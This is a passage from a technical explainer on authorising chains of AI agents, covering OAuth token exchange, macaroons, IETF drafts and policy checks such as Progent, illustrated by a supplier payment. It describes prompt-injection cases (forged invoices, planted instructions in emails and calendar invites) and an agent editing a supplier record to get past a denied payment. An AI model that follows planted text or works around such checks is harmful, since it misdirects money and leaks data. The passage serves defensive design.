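The first three claims give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time, which is counted in seconds from the start of 1970. The top-level `sub` (subject) is Dana, for whom the action takes place. The outer `act` (actor) names the program acting now, the payments sub-agent, and the `act` inside it names the program that acted before. With more hand-overs, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested.

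A related claim, `may_act`, identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor. If the token from Dana's agent contained `"may_act": {"sub": "payments-subagent"}`, the authorisation server could use it at step 3 to decide whether the sub-agent may act for Dana. The `act` claim then records that the delegation has happened.

The `actor_token` is optional. Without it, the server has no second party to name, so it can issue only an impersonation token, in which the bank would see Dana but no agent.

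### Why the nested record does not limit anything

Jones and colleagues describe the nested actors as informational only. When the bank decides whether to allow the payment, it must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. If it follows the standard, it can refuse because it distrusts the payments sub-agent, but not because it distrusts Dana's agent, which is nested one level deeper.

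The record could not limit the payment in any case, because an `act` entry contains only details that identify the actor. An expiry time or intended recipient has no meaning inside it, and it has no field for what each earlier actor was allowed to do. The authorisation server sets the top-level `scope`, which applies to the whole token. A careful server would narrow the scope at each exchange, but the standard does not require this.

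In the earlier invoice task, the user permitted only reading, but the finance sub-agent had a credential for payments. Token exchange could produce the same failure even if the list of actors is correct. If the server's policy lets the finance sub-agent obtain payment tokens on request, the bank receives a validly signed token that names the user and the right sub-agent and has the scope "payments". In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the service receives the final scope but cannot verify whether the agents in between narrowed or expanded it.

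Even the list of actors can be unreliable across systems. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the list over several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, which differ in how much of the list each recipient sees. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that different kinds of token represent the actor inconsistently.

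### Permission for one payment

A scope such as "payments" says nothing about the payee or the amount. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), add a field called `authorization_details` for this. A request for the Harlow payment, with field names from the standard's own payment example, could contain:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
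  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "18400.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Harlow",
  "creditorAccount": {
    "iban": "(Harlow's account number)"
  }
}
```

The authorisation server shows these details to whoever has to consent. It then gives the bank the approved details, usually by copying them into the token, and the bank checks the payment order against them. The server must refuse a request that has an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. If a programmer misspells the amount field's name, the request fails, which is safer than issuing a token with no limit on the amount.

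This suits an agent better than permission given at the start, because the agent can write the request after reading the invoice. But the agent still supplies the details, so if it copied a thief's account number from a forged invoice, the bank would enforce the wrong payee.

The format doesn't determine whose consent counts either. For a payment above Dana's limit, the employer would have to configure the server to ask the finance manager. The example also has no field for the number of payments, so the sub-agent might pay the invoice twice before the token expires unless the bank recognises the repeated order.

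A program that lists several actions and data types in one object is requesting every combination of them. For example, listing the actions "read" and "write" with the data types "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. A program that should only read contacts and only write photos has to send two separate objects. Combining them into one makes it easy to request more than the task needs.

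Lodderstedt and colleagues also acknowledge that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests to see which allows more. A field-by-field comparison can give the wrong answer because the right to write includes the right to read in one service but may not in another, so each service has to define its own method. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) aims to remove a simpler obstacle. A program currently has no standard way to find out how a service expects it to describe a request, so developers have to agree on this in advance, which an agent could not do if it encountered a new service in the middle of a task.

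### Inside one company and between companies

The ledger entry and cash forecast at step 6 happen inside the employer's systems. Transaction tokens, which the IETF's OAuth working group is developing, are designed for this kind of work. They carry context from one internal service to the next, and the services cannot alter it. If the employer used them, the forecasting software could receive Dana's name and the purpose of her original request along with the update, even though her agent never contacted that software.

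The bank is a separate organisation and would probably not accept tokens from the employer's server. A second working-group draft, on identity chaining across domains, covers this situation. Liu and colleagues summarise it as token exchange combined with an older standard for signed grants. The sub-agent would first exchange its token at the employer's server for a signed statement addressed to the bank's authorisation server. It would then present the statement to the bank's server, which would issue its own token according to its own rules.

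Meaning can be lost between the two servers because each may add, change or remove claims, and the draft does not define how to represent translated claims. For example, the employer's server might record that a finance manager approved the payment, but the bank may not be able to use that fact unless the two organisations have agreed on a format. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) adds that neither transaction tokens nor identity chaining proves that authority never increases from one link to the next.

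### Narrowing over three hand-overs

Narrowing is the rule that each delegation may pass on the same authority or less, never more. Let A₀ be the authority at the start, treated as the set of all actions it allows, and let Rᵢ be the set of actions requested at hand-over i. The recipient gets only the actions that belong to both sets:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Rᵢ

An intersection can never contain anything that was missing from either set, so the last recipient's authority lies within that of everyone before it.

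Suppose the finance manager has approved payments of up to 20,000 euros each to three suppliers, Harlow, Brandt and Osei, until noon. The payments sub-agent submits the order through a bank connector, which is a small separate program.

| Hand-over | Requested | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Read orders and pay; all three suppliers; up to €20,000; until 12:00 |
| 1. To Dana's agent | Read orders and pay; Harlow; up to €20,000; until 18:00 | Read orders and pay; Harlow; up to €20,000; until 12:00 |
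| 2. To the payments sub-agent | Pay; Harlow; up to €25,000; until 11:00 | Pay; Harlow; up to €20,000; until 11:00 |
| 3. To the bank connector | Read orders and pay; Harlow and Brandt; up to €18,400; until 10:05 | Pay; Harlow; up to €18,400; until 10:05 |

Each step after the start requests some authority that is not available to it, and the intersection removes that authority. The sub-agent cannot raise the amount to 25,000 euros, and the connector cannot regain permission to pay Brandt once Dana's agent has lost it. If planted text led the connector to request a payment to a fourth company, the intersection would be empty and the payment would not go through.

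The limits in this case apply to each payment separately. If the sub-agent started three connectors with the same authority, each could send 18,400 euros, and the total would be 55,200. Every hand-over would still obey the narrowing rule. (A later section covers permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result.)

Narrowing authority also requires someone to predict what a recipient will need. If the payments sub-agent later needs to look at a purchase order, it has to ask Dana's agent for more authority. Ibrahim and Li think this is a general weakness of OAuth for agents, because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, but an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed. A chain of delegations would also need several nested tokens.

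They propose keeping delegations in a shared graph of people, agents and resources, which the system evaluates at every action. A delegation can have conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". They still want authority to narrow along the chain, but they consider it more practical to specify a range of resources than to list every action. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. The system applies these conditions in addition to the existing access rules, so the agent cannot get more access than those rules permit. This suits a company that controls all the systems involved, but Dana's employer would find it harder to persuade a bank to consult its graph.

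### Macaroons and the 2026 drafts

The macaroon, a token design from 2014, lets a holder narrow its own token without contacting a server. The service that issues it has a secret key k. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code, to calculate a first code from the token's identifier. Each restriction, or caveat, then produces a new code from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
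sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code. Dana's agent can add the caveat "payee is Harlow", calculate the new code and pass the new token to the sub-agent. The sub-agent can add further caveats but cannot remove this one, because it can't work out the earlier code from the latest one. The bank starts from k, recalculates the codes and allows the payment only if every caveat holds. Adding a caveat therefore produces an intersection automatically, and nobody has to compare an old permission with a new one.

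Surapani and colleagues note that the service must be able to interpret the caveats. The bank can check a payee or an amount, but it probably cannot check "only if this payment is necessary for the task". Asor objects that whoever checks a macaroon needs the secret used to create it. This matters little if the bank both issues and checks the macaroon. If the employer issued it, the bank would need the employer's secret and could use it to create macaroons of its own.

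Asor's draft therefore uses public-key signatures, which a service can verify without being able to create them. Each token defines its authority using rich authorisation details with added limits, such as a maximum number or a list of permitted values. Each later token also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can attach it to a parent token with broader authority.

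The service receives the whole series of tokens and refuses the action if any check fails. It verifies the signatures and fingerprints, the length of the chain and the expiry times. It also checks that each token allows no more than the one before it. A later token must not drop a limit set by an earlier one, and the service refuses the action if it doesn't recognise a type of limit. The service then checks that the caller has the private key linked to the last token, consults a list of withdrawn tokens and compares the requested action with the last token's authority. It can do all this without contacting an authorisation server, apart from occasional updates to the list.

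The draft requires a valid signature on every token but specifies a trusted key only for the first. It leaves open how each later signature is linked to the holder of the previous token, so someone who copied a token might be able to attach a new one to it. The draft also acknowledges that the earlier, broader token stays valid after a hand-over, and that the format does not limit how many recipients one agent can delegate to. Asor claims that prompt injection cannot lead a later agent to use authority that the earlier one lacked. This may be true, but an attacker does not need extra authority to cause a wrong payment within the limits.

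Liu and colleagues involve the authorisation server in every hand-over. Their proposed claim, `delegation_chain`, is a list of server-signed records of who delegated to whom and when. A record can also contain the scope and detailed policy for that hand-over, and the delegating agent's signature. The policy must be at least as strict as the previous one. The server can pause for a person's consent before it issues the token.

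| | Macaroons | Asor | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority? | Any holder | The issuer of each new token | The delegating agent, subject to the server's check |
| What does the final service need? | The secret key | The trusted public key of the first issuer and the whole series of tokens | The server's signature on each record |
| How does the design prevent widening? | Every caveat must hold | The service compares neighbouring tokens | The server enforces equal or stricter limits |

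The optional fields could weaken the design by Liu and colleagues in practice. A record that leaves out both scope and policy identifies the parties but may not show what limit applied at that point. Their example policy is a short program in Rego, a language for access rules, and it can be hard to tell whether one program is stricter than another. The current version of the design also covers only a single line of delegations, so it doesn't handle branches that meet again at the same agent.

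### Which of these are standards?

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. The label "Standards Track" on an individual draft means that its author hopes it will become a standard. A working-group draft has more support because a group has agreed to work on it. Proposed Standard is the first formal level of an IETF standard.

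| Text | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | Proposed Standard, RFC 8693 | January 2020 |
| Rich authorisation requests, by Lodderstedt and colleagues | Proposed Standard, RFC 9396 | May 2023 |
| Identity chaining across domains | Working-group draft, version 17 | 19 July 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft | Cited without an RFC number in April 2026 |
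| Actor profile, by McGuinness | Individual draft | 30 April 2026, expiry 1 November |
| Delegation chain, by Liu and colleagues | Individual draft | 6 June 2026, expiry 8 December |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft | 15 June 2026, expiry 17 December |
| Request metadata, by Zehavi | Individual draft | June 2026 |
| Attenuated delegation, by Asor | Individual draft | 27 August 2026, expiry 28 February 2027 |

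Macaroons come from a research paper and are not an IETF standard. None of the designs here that enforce narrowing over several hand-overs has even reached the working-group stage. Asor hopes to merge his approach with two other individual drafts, so the details may change considerably. A company that builds on any of these designs now should expect to rewrite its code. Alternatively, it could use token exchange and rich authorisation requests today and enforce the narrowing on its own server, but an outside bank would have to trust that server to do so.

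### Token rules in agent protocols

Agents often reach tools through MCP, the protocol used by the public tool servers that Stein counted. Ibrahim and Li note that MCP requires OAuth 2.1, which makes it more secure for programs to obtain tokens but does not change how delegation or scope works. Under MCP's June 2025 authorisation rules, a tool server may accept only tokens issued for that server, and it may not forward a client's token to another service that it calls.

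At step 3, for example, Dana's agent might query the purchase orders through an MCP server that sits in front of the database. If the server forwarded the agent's token, the request would appear to come directly from the agent, with no sign of the server. The database would also have to accept a token meant for the server, and a service that accepts tokens meant for others will accept stolen ones too. The server therefore has to obtain a separate token for the database. Jones and colleagues describe this use of token exchange, in which a service exchanges the token it received for one that suits the system behind it.

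The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different vendors find and call each other. Its 2025 versions rely on ordinary web security for credentials. An agent publishes the login methods it accepts, and the caller obtains a credential separately and sends it with each request. At step 5, the payments sub-agent could therefore verify that Dana's agent is calling, but the token would determine how much authority came with the call. Surapani and colleagues describe a proposal that would give each hand-over in both protocols a token with limited authority and evidence of where that authority came from. They regard it as an early idea, and it can work only if the operators of tool servers adopt it.

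## What does the check at a single step examine?

Suppose the delegation behind step 5 is valid. A finance manager has approved a payment to Harlow of up to 20,000 euros, and the approval expires at 11:00. Dana's agent has passed that authority to the payments sub-agent, whose token lists the people and programs involved. At 10:02 the sub-agent's model proposes a transfer of 18,400 euros. A program still has to compare the transfer with what the manager approved before it reaches the bank.

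### From proposal to result

Two components carry out the check. The enforcement point sits between the model and the tool and can stop a call. The decision point holds the rules and determines whether the call complies with them. Both may be parts of one program, but a large company may prefer many enforcement points to share one decision point, so that its staff maintain only one set of rules.

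1. The model produces a tool call with a payee, an account number and an amount.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call and puts the arguments into a standard form. A German invoice may write the amount as "18.400" and an English one as "18,400", and some account numbers contain spaces.
3. The enforcement point sends the call to the decision point, together with the token, the time and any record of where the arguments came from.
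4. The decision point looks up whatever else the rules require, such as Harlow's entry in the supplier database, and applies the rules.
5. The enforcement point carries out the result. If the decision is to allow the call, it forwards exactly the call that the decision point examined. If the decision is to deny it, the agent gets an error message. It can also hold the call until a missing approval arrives, which a later section covers.

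The model has no part in steps 2 to 5. It can propose the same transfer again with a better explanation, but the rules don't take the explanation into account.

### The inputs

Surapani and colleagues describe a call by seven items, which also serve as a list of what a check can examine.

| Input | Value at step 5 |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Finance manager and Dana, then Dana's agent, then the payments sub-agent |
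| Operation | Transfer money |
| Resource | The company's bank account |
| Arguments | Payee Harlow, account ending in 7731, €18,400 |
| Scope | Payment to Harlow, up to €20,000 |
| Time and context | 10:02, with an approval valid until 11:00 |
| Origin of the content | Amount and account number from an invoice attached to an email |

The check also examines the origin of the content. Surapani and colleagues propose stricter rules for arguments from untrusted sources. A complete ban would not work for Dana, because the amount of a supplier payment normally comes from the supplier. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) more usefully distinguish information that can inform a decision from information that can grant authority. In their example, a trusted directory can help identify an approved recipient, but it cannot authorize sending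 that person anything more. Likewise, Harlow's invoice can establish the amount Harlow is requesting, but it can't authorize the payment. It is also a poor source for the account number if the company already has one on file.

### A denial at step 5

The supplier database lists a Harlow account ending in 2046, but the payment account on the invoice ends in 7731. The following rule is one way to catch this mismatch.

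```
WHEN payments-subagent calls bank.transfer(payee, account, amount):

    grant  = the authority stated in the caller's token
    record = the supplier database entry for payee

    IF grant has expired                    THEN deny
    IF grant does not cover bank.transfer   THEN deny
    IF payee is not the grant's payee       THEN deny
    IF amount > the grant's maximum         THEN deny
    IF record does not exist                THEN deny
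    IF account ≠ the record's account       THEN deny

    allow
```

The call passes the first five tests. The approval is still valid, the sub-agent may use the transfer tool, Harlow is the approved payee and a known supplier, and 18,400 is below 20,000. The last test fails, so the enforcement point stops the payment. A check that covered only the agent, the tool and the amount would have allowed the payment to whoever controls the other account.

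This rule cannot distinguish fraud from a genuine change of bank. If Harlow has moved its account, the denial delays a legitimate payment until someone at the company confirms the new number through another channel. The employer might therefore hold such calls instead of denying them.

The test also works only if the agent cannot change the record it relies on. After a denial, the error message enters the model's context, and the model may look for another way to finish the task. If it can edit the supplier database, it could "correct" Harlow's account number to match the invoice and try again, and the payment would pass every test. The PocketOS agent dealt with an obstacle in much the same way.

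The rule would also miss a second payment of last month's invoice, because every line would still pass. Catching the duplicate requires a record of earlier payments. The next section covers checks of this kind.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Companies usually write access rules in one of three forms. Role-based rules give permissions to everyone with a certain job. Attribute-based rules compare facts about the caller, the action, the resource and the circumstances. Relationship-based rules depend on connections, such as who owns a document or who belongs to a team.

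| Form | Possible rule for step 5 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Programs with the role "payer" may call the transfer tool | Payee, amount, account and task |
| Attribute | The amount must not exceed the approved maximum, and the account must match the one on record | Whether the facts it compares are reliable |
| Relationship | An agent may pay from an account if it acts for someone who may approve payments from it | The amount, unless the rule has an added condition |

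The role rule would have allowed the Harlow payment. The employer could create a separate role for every supplier and amount, but it would soon have more roles than employees. Surapani and colleagues give a similar example, a "support assistant" role that covers permissions that should vary with the customer and the sensitivity of the case.

The attribute rule is the only one in the table that stops the payment, but it depends on a trustworthy source for its facts. Suppose the rule also required the purpose of the transfer to be "approved invoice", and the sub-agent's model filled in the purpose. A model that had accepted the forged invoice would probably enter that. Surapani and colleagues write that if the system has no trustworthy source for an attribute, the rule either refuses too much or relies on the model it is supposed to control.

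Relationship rules work well for detecting missing authority. If only the finance manager may approve payments from the account, a chain started by Dana alone fails, however many agents it passes through. The supplier database could also store the link between Harlow and its account as a relationship, so the forms overlap. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining them, with roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the details of a call and relationships for who is connected to whom. They find that none of the three is enough on its own to establish whether a whole series of steps stays within an approved purpose.

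### Four places for the check

The same rule protects against different things depending on where it runs.

| Place | Facts available at step 5 | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Everything in the model's context | Any call the model makes despite the instruction |
| Agent's host program | The task, the arguments and possibly their origin | Calls that reach the service by another route |
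| Gateway in front of the tools | The token, the arguments and the company's records | Harmful calls that fit the token, and calls that bypass the gateway |
| The service itself | The order, the credential and the service's own limits | Calls that the credential permits but the task does not |

An instruction in the prompt takes little effort to add and can prevent the model from proposing some bad actions, but nothing enforces it, as the PocketOS deletion apparently showed. Surapani and colleagues give another reason not to leave enforcement to the model. Training rewards a measurable proxy for what the designers want, and models sometimes learn to satisfy the proxy in ways that defeat its purpose. A model's goal is therefore an unreliable guide to what its user has authorised.

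They use an invented case to compare the other three places. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the model proposes to look up the salary and then send an email.

The host program has the best information. If it tracks where text came from, it can connect the proposed email to the invitation, and it can refuse both calls because the task covers only reading the calendar. A simpler wrapper around the email tool could still block emails to outside recipients, but it could not distinguish this message from one the user had requested. Both checks fail if a sub-agent contacts the mail server directly.

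A gateway covers every agent whose calls pass through it. In the calendar case, it receives a valid token and an outside address. If the token doesn't describe the task, the gateway must either refuse all outside email or let this message through.

The mail service can apply its own rules to a call however it arrives, but it often has only the credential to judge by. Similarly, Dana's bank can enforce the account's payment limit but has no access to her employer's supplier database.

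Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single place has both a full view of the workflow and control of the final operation, so they recommend several layers of checks. A gateway run by the employer is probably the best place for the account comparison in the Harlow case. It can query the supplier database, and it covers every agent that makes payments, as long as none of them has a bank key that works without the gateway.

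Some protection works below the level of tool calls. A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can access. It can stop a command that erases a disk, but it can't determine whether an email fits the user's task. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that intercept a browser's web requests or confine the programs behind MCP tools. Such systems can catch actions that a check inside the agent's software might miss.

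### Follow-on operations and misleading labels

No agent makes the ledger entry or the cash forecast at step 6, so the checks on agents' calls do not cover them. Zhou and Zhang point out more generally that one action by an agent can have effects in several tools and services, some of them delayed, and that a check on the initial call does not cover all of these effects.

The accounting software can check its own entries if it receives enough information about the payment. Alternatively, whoever writes the rule for transfers can treat the ledger entry as one of the transfer's effects and have the rule block any payment that would cause a wrong entry. To do that, they need to know which operations follow from a transfer.

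A tool's name can also be misleading. The credit report at step 4 might come from a tool called `get_credit_report`, which looks like a harmless read, but calling it spends the employer's money and reveals to the data provider that the company is investigating Harlow. A rule that automatically allows all reads would permit both effects. Some services also change stored data when they receive a request labelled as a read, for instance by marking a message as seen or creating a missing record.

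Surapani and colleagues list three ways a tool's description can mislead: a malicious provider may write it to manipulate the model, an honest provider may leave out side effects, or the program may have changed since someone wrote the description. They recommend classifying tools by verified behaviour and tying each approval to a particular version. Some research systems establish a tool's behaviour by analysing its source code or observing what it does. That works well for the employer's own tools, but the employer can't inspect the data provider's code. It is safer to treat every call to the data provider's tools as a possible purchase and disclosure until someone has established otherwise.

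### Rules for a task nobody foresaw

Finance staff can write the account rule by hand because every supplier payment needs it. Hand-written rules are clear and can be tested in advance, but they cover only situations that someone has considered and facts that the system can observe. Zhou and Zhang discuss tools that turn written company policies into executable rules, though a mistake in the translation becomes a mistake in the check.

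Dana could also ask her agent to do something nobody has written rules for, such as comparing delivery times across five suppliers and booking a call with the slowest. A language model can generate rules from her request, and ordinary code can then enforce them. The model's judgement affects what the rules say, but once they exist, each tool call either complies with them or fails.

### How Progent generates and enforces rules

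Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a detailed version of this approach. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it under certain conditions, and specifies what to do with a blocked call. Slightly simplified, two rules for step 5 could be:

```
forbid bank.transfer when not (account in [registered accounts])
       fallback: return "account not registered"

allow  bank.transfer when payee == "Harlow" and amount <= 20000
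       fallback: return "payment outside limits"
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. By default, the message explains the refusal and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish its task, but the agent may also try another way to reach the supplier database, which is a reason to keep the database out of its reach.

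A language model writes the rules for a task from only the user's request and the list of tools. The rules may need to change as the agent works. A model first decides, without access to a tool call's result, whether the call might require an update. If so, a model writes new rules with the result in its context.

The new policy could contain permissions that an attacker planted. Progent therefore compares it with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The solver tests whether

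A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where P′ is the new policy. If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. Depending on the settings, a person may decide, or the system may approve or refuse all expansions.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, which requires an expansion of the agent's permissions so that it can read more mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can automatically limit posts to that name. Another email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Adding permission to send that email would be a second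 expansion, which the approver can refuse.

### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues used two benchmarks with instructions planted in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. In the main tests, gpt-4o (2024) ran the agent and wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, they added a fixed rule that allowed harmless read-only tools. They approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user.

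| Benchmark and agent model | Treatment of rule updates | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, gpt-4o | No updates | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-4o | All approved | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-4o | Careful human review | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | All approved | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, gpt-4o | All approved | 70.3% | 3.9% |

In the reported tests, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks on both benchmarks with Progent as without it. With some other agent models, Progent slightly reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. Three attacks designed to manipulate the rule updates, such as planted text asking for permission to use all tools, increased the attack success rate only marginally.

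These are strong results for a fairly simple mechanism. The 1.0% figure measures how good the generated rules were and how well ordinary code enforced them. It does not test the solver's protection, because the system approved every expansion and so the solver's verdict blocked nothing. The initial rules alone produced most of the improvement.

The 0% result depends on an ideal reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would never allow unrestricted transfers and would reject any malicious address. But only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to consider. At that rate, a chain with 50 updates would produce about three requests for approval.

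### When the generated policy is wrong

Progent can correctly enforce a rule that is itself bad. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a mistaken approval can lead to rules that allow more than the task needs. On ASB, most failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules that used extra human knowledge reduced successful attacks there to zero.

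The Harlow payment shows how the solver's test could fail to prevent a theft. Dana's request does not include an account number, so the model might initially write a rule that allows a transfer to Harlow at any account. After the agent reads the forged invoice, the model could update the rule to allow only the account ending in 7731, which belongs to the thief. The new rule allows fewer calls than the old one, so Progent would classify the change as a narrowing and apply it without approval.

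A fixed rule could prevent this. Progent lets companies write general policies that take priority over the generated ones, so the employer could forbid transfers to unregistered accounts, and no update for a single task could override that rule. It seems sensible for people to write the few rules that protect money and sensitive data, and for a model to fill in the limits specific to the task.

Other attacks stay within the permissions that a task needs. Shi and colleagues did not design Progent to stop these, and they removed two AgentDojo travel tasks in which an attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent also does not control what the agent writes in its reply to the user. When Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its MCP tools, it can't check the agent's built-in tools.

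*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise warns that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause a policy update to loosen them. The paper appears to describe an earlier version of Progent. The solver now detects such loosening, but whoever handles approvals still has to refuse it.

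### Adding agents to existing access rules

The shared graph of delegations that Ibrahim and Li proposed in June 2026 gives agents a second way to get access, alongside the employer's existing rules for people. For a given resource, let

- H be the people who have the permission
- D be the agents with a valid chain of delegation from someone in H
- S be the agents with an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to.

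The people and agents with access are then

H ∪ (D ∩ S).

The rules for people stay the same, but an agent needs both a delegation from a permitted person and an active session in the right area. If Dana loses access to purchase orders, her agent loses the access that depended on hers. The agent also loses access if its session ends, even though the delegation remains.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the system never grants an agent access without such a person, chain and session. The proof assumes that the existing rules meet certain conditions and that the stored relationships are accurate. The guarantee does not require the delegation to cover the particular action. If Dana can read and edit a folder, a plain delegation from her could give an agent both rights within its session's area. Limiting the agent to reading requires a further condition on the delegation. Without that condition, the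 framework could allow the earlier failure again, in which a finance sub-agent received more than read permission.

The speed tests used artificial models of Google Drive and Slack, in 13 scenarios with up to about 786,000 stored relationships. Each scenario ran 1,000 operations on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. With agents added, the median check took between about 2 and 7 milliseconds, at most 1.32 times as long as without them. The mean time was up to 2.2 times as long, because a minority of checks were much slower. Only the runs with agents included updates to the relationships, so the comparison was not quite equal.

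A few milliseconds of delay would hardly matter to an agent that waits much longer for its model to respond. But the benchmark used no working agents or attacks, so it provides no evidence about how many harmful actions the framework would stop or how much useful work it would block.

### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising agents and compare them with ten families of existing mechanisms. Two of the researchers independently rated all 70 combinations and initially disagreed on nine.

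| Requirement | Meaning for the Harlow payment | What existing mechanisms leave unmet |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attribution | The payment traces back to the people behind it | Chains that cross between organisations |
| 2. Explicit delegation | The grant states the action, payee, limits and purpose | A shared format for describing tasks |
| 3. Narrowing | No agent passes on more than it received | Proof of narrowing that other systems can verify |
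| 4. Limits on combination | Permitted steps do not add up to a forbidden result | Any mechanism that enforces this for a whole task |
| 5. Limits in time | Authority ends when the task ends or changes | Withdrawal that reaches sub-agents and pending calls |
| 6. Enforcement at each call | A component outside the model can stop the transfer | A standard that ensures every call passes a check |
| 7. Reliable records | Dana and her employer can later establish what happened | Records that connect several organisations |

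The fourth requirement has the weakest support, as it is the only one for which no family of mechanisms scored above "partial". The sixth has more support because several research systems, including Progent, can stop individual calls. These ratings cover the literature the review selected, so they could miss unpublished commercial systems.

Products can meet some requirements well and others not at all. The review used official documentation to assess Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service for running agents. It rated the service's enforcement "substantial" because every call passes through Amazon's permission system. But when one agent calls another, the second works with permissions attached to an Amazon role, not a narrowed version of what the user delegated. The review therefore gave the service no credit for the third or fourth requirement.

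Surapani and colleagues say that a company with one agent, a fixed set of tools and no outside partners can begin with attribution and enforcement, and add reliable records where it must demonstrate compliance. They consider all seven critical for chains that involve several agents and organisations. Dana's chain involves two agents, a data provider and a bank.

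## Can permitted steps add up to a forbidden result?

At step 4 of the Harlow chain, Dana's agent buys a credit report on Harlow, and at step 7 it emails Harlow about the payment. Suppose the data provider's licence lets Dana's employer use the report internally but not show it to anyone else. The agent then writes: "Your money will arrive on Thursday. Your credit score has dropped to 41, so we may need new terms." This can happen without an attacker, because the model may have written more than Dana wanted.

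Suppose the employer has approved the purchase of the report and the email goes to the address in the supplier database. A check that examines each call alone would allow both, because nothing in the email call identifies the number 41 as licensed data. A rule could search outgoing mail for the word "credit", but the model might write "rating" or "your finances" instead. To find the problem, a check needs a record of earlier actions or of where the text came from.

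### What the right to read leaves open

Zhou and Zhang argue that each boundary the data crosses needs its own authorization decision, because access to a document may not include authority to send it. In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records. It needs separate permission to read the records, to send them to an outside service for analysis, to share the draft with a reviewing agent and to deliver the result.

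The right to read the credit report leaves similar questions open. May the agent save the report in a shared folder, or pass it to the payments sub-agent? If the employer rents its language model from another company, even putting the report into the model's context sends it outside. (A later section covers licence terms as law.)

Derived information is harder to control than copied information. An email that asks Harlow for stricter terms "after a recent review" contains no figure from the report but still reveals something about it.

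### Forbidding combinations of actions

One remedy is to limit which actions can occur in the same session. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* does this with a gateway that records what the agents have done since the user's request. The gateway assigns each tool to an action type, such as "read licensed data" or "send outside the company". It checks each new call, together with the types already used, against a list of forbidden combinations.

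The scope of an agent has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources it may use, A the action types it may perform, and D the classes of data it may handle. X contains pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. When authority passes to another agent, the gateway joins the scope of the delegating agent with the scope of the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

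Permissions intersect, as in the narrowing rule, but prohibitions accumulate, so the recipient has to obey both lists. Here is the formula applied to step 5, with a payments role that may also send payment notices:

| Part | Dana's agent | Payments role | Payments sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Mail server, purchase orders, data provider, bank account | Mail server, purchase orders, supplier database, bank account | Mail server, purchase orders, bank account |
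| A | Read internal, read licensed, pay, send outside | Read internal, edit supplier, pay, send outside | Read internal, pay, send outside |
| D | Internal, licensed | Internal | Internal |
| X | {read licensed, send outside} | {edit supplier, pay} | {read licensed, send outside}, {edit supplier, pay} |

Once Dana's agent has read the credit report, the gateway blocks any message to an outsider. It also blocks such messages from the payments sub-agent, which never received the report, because all agents in the session share one history. Dana's agent therefore cannot avoid the ban by asking another agent to send the message.

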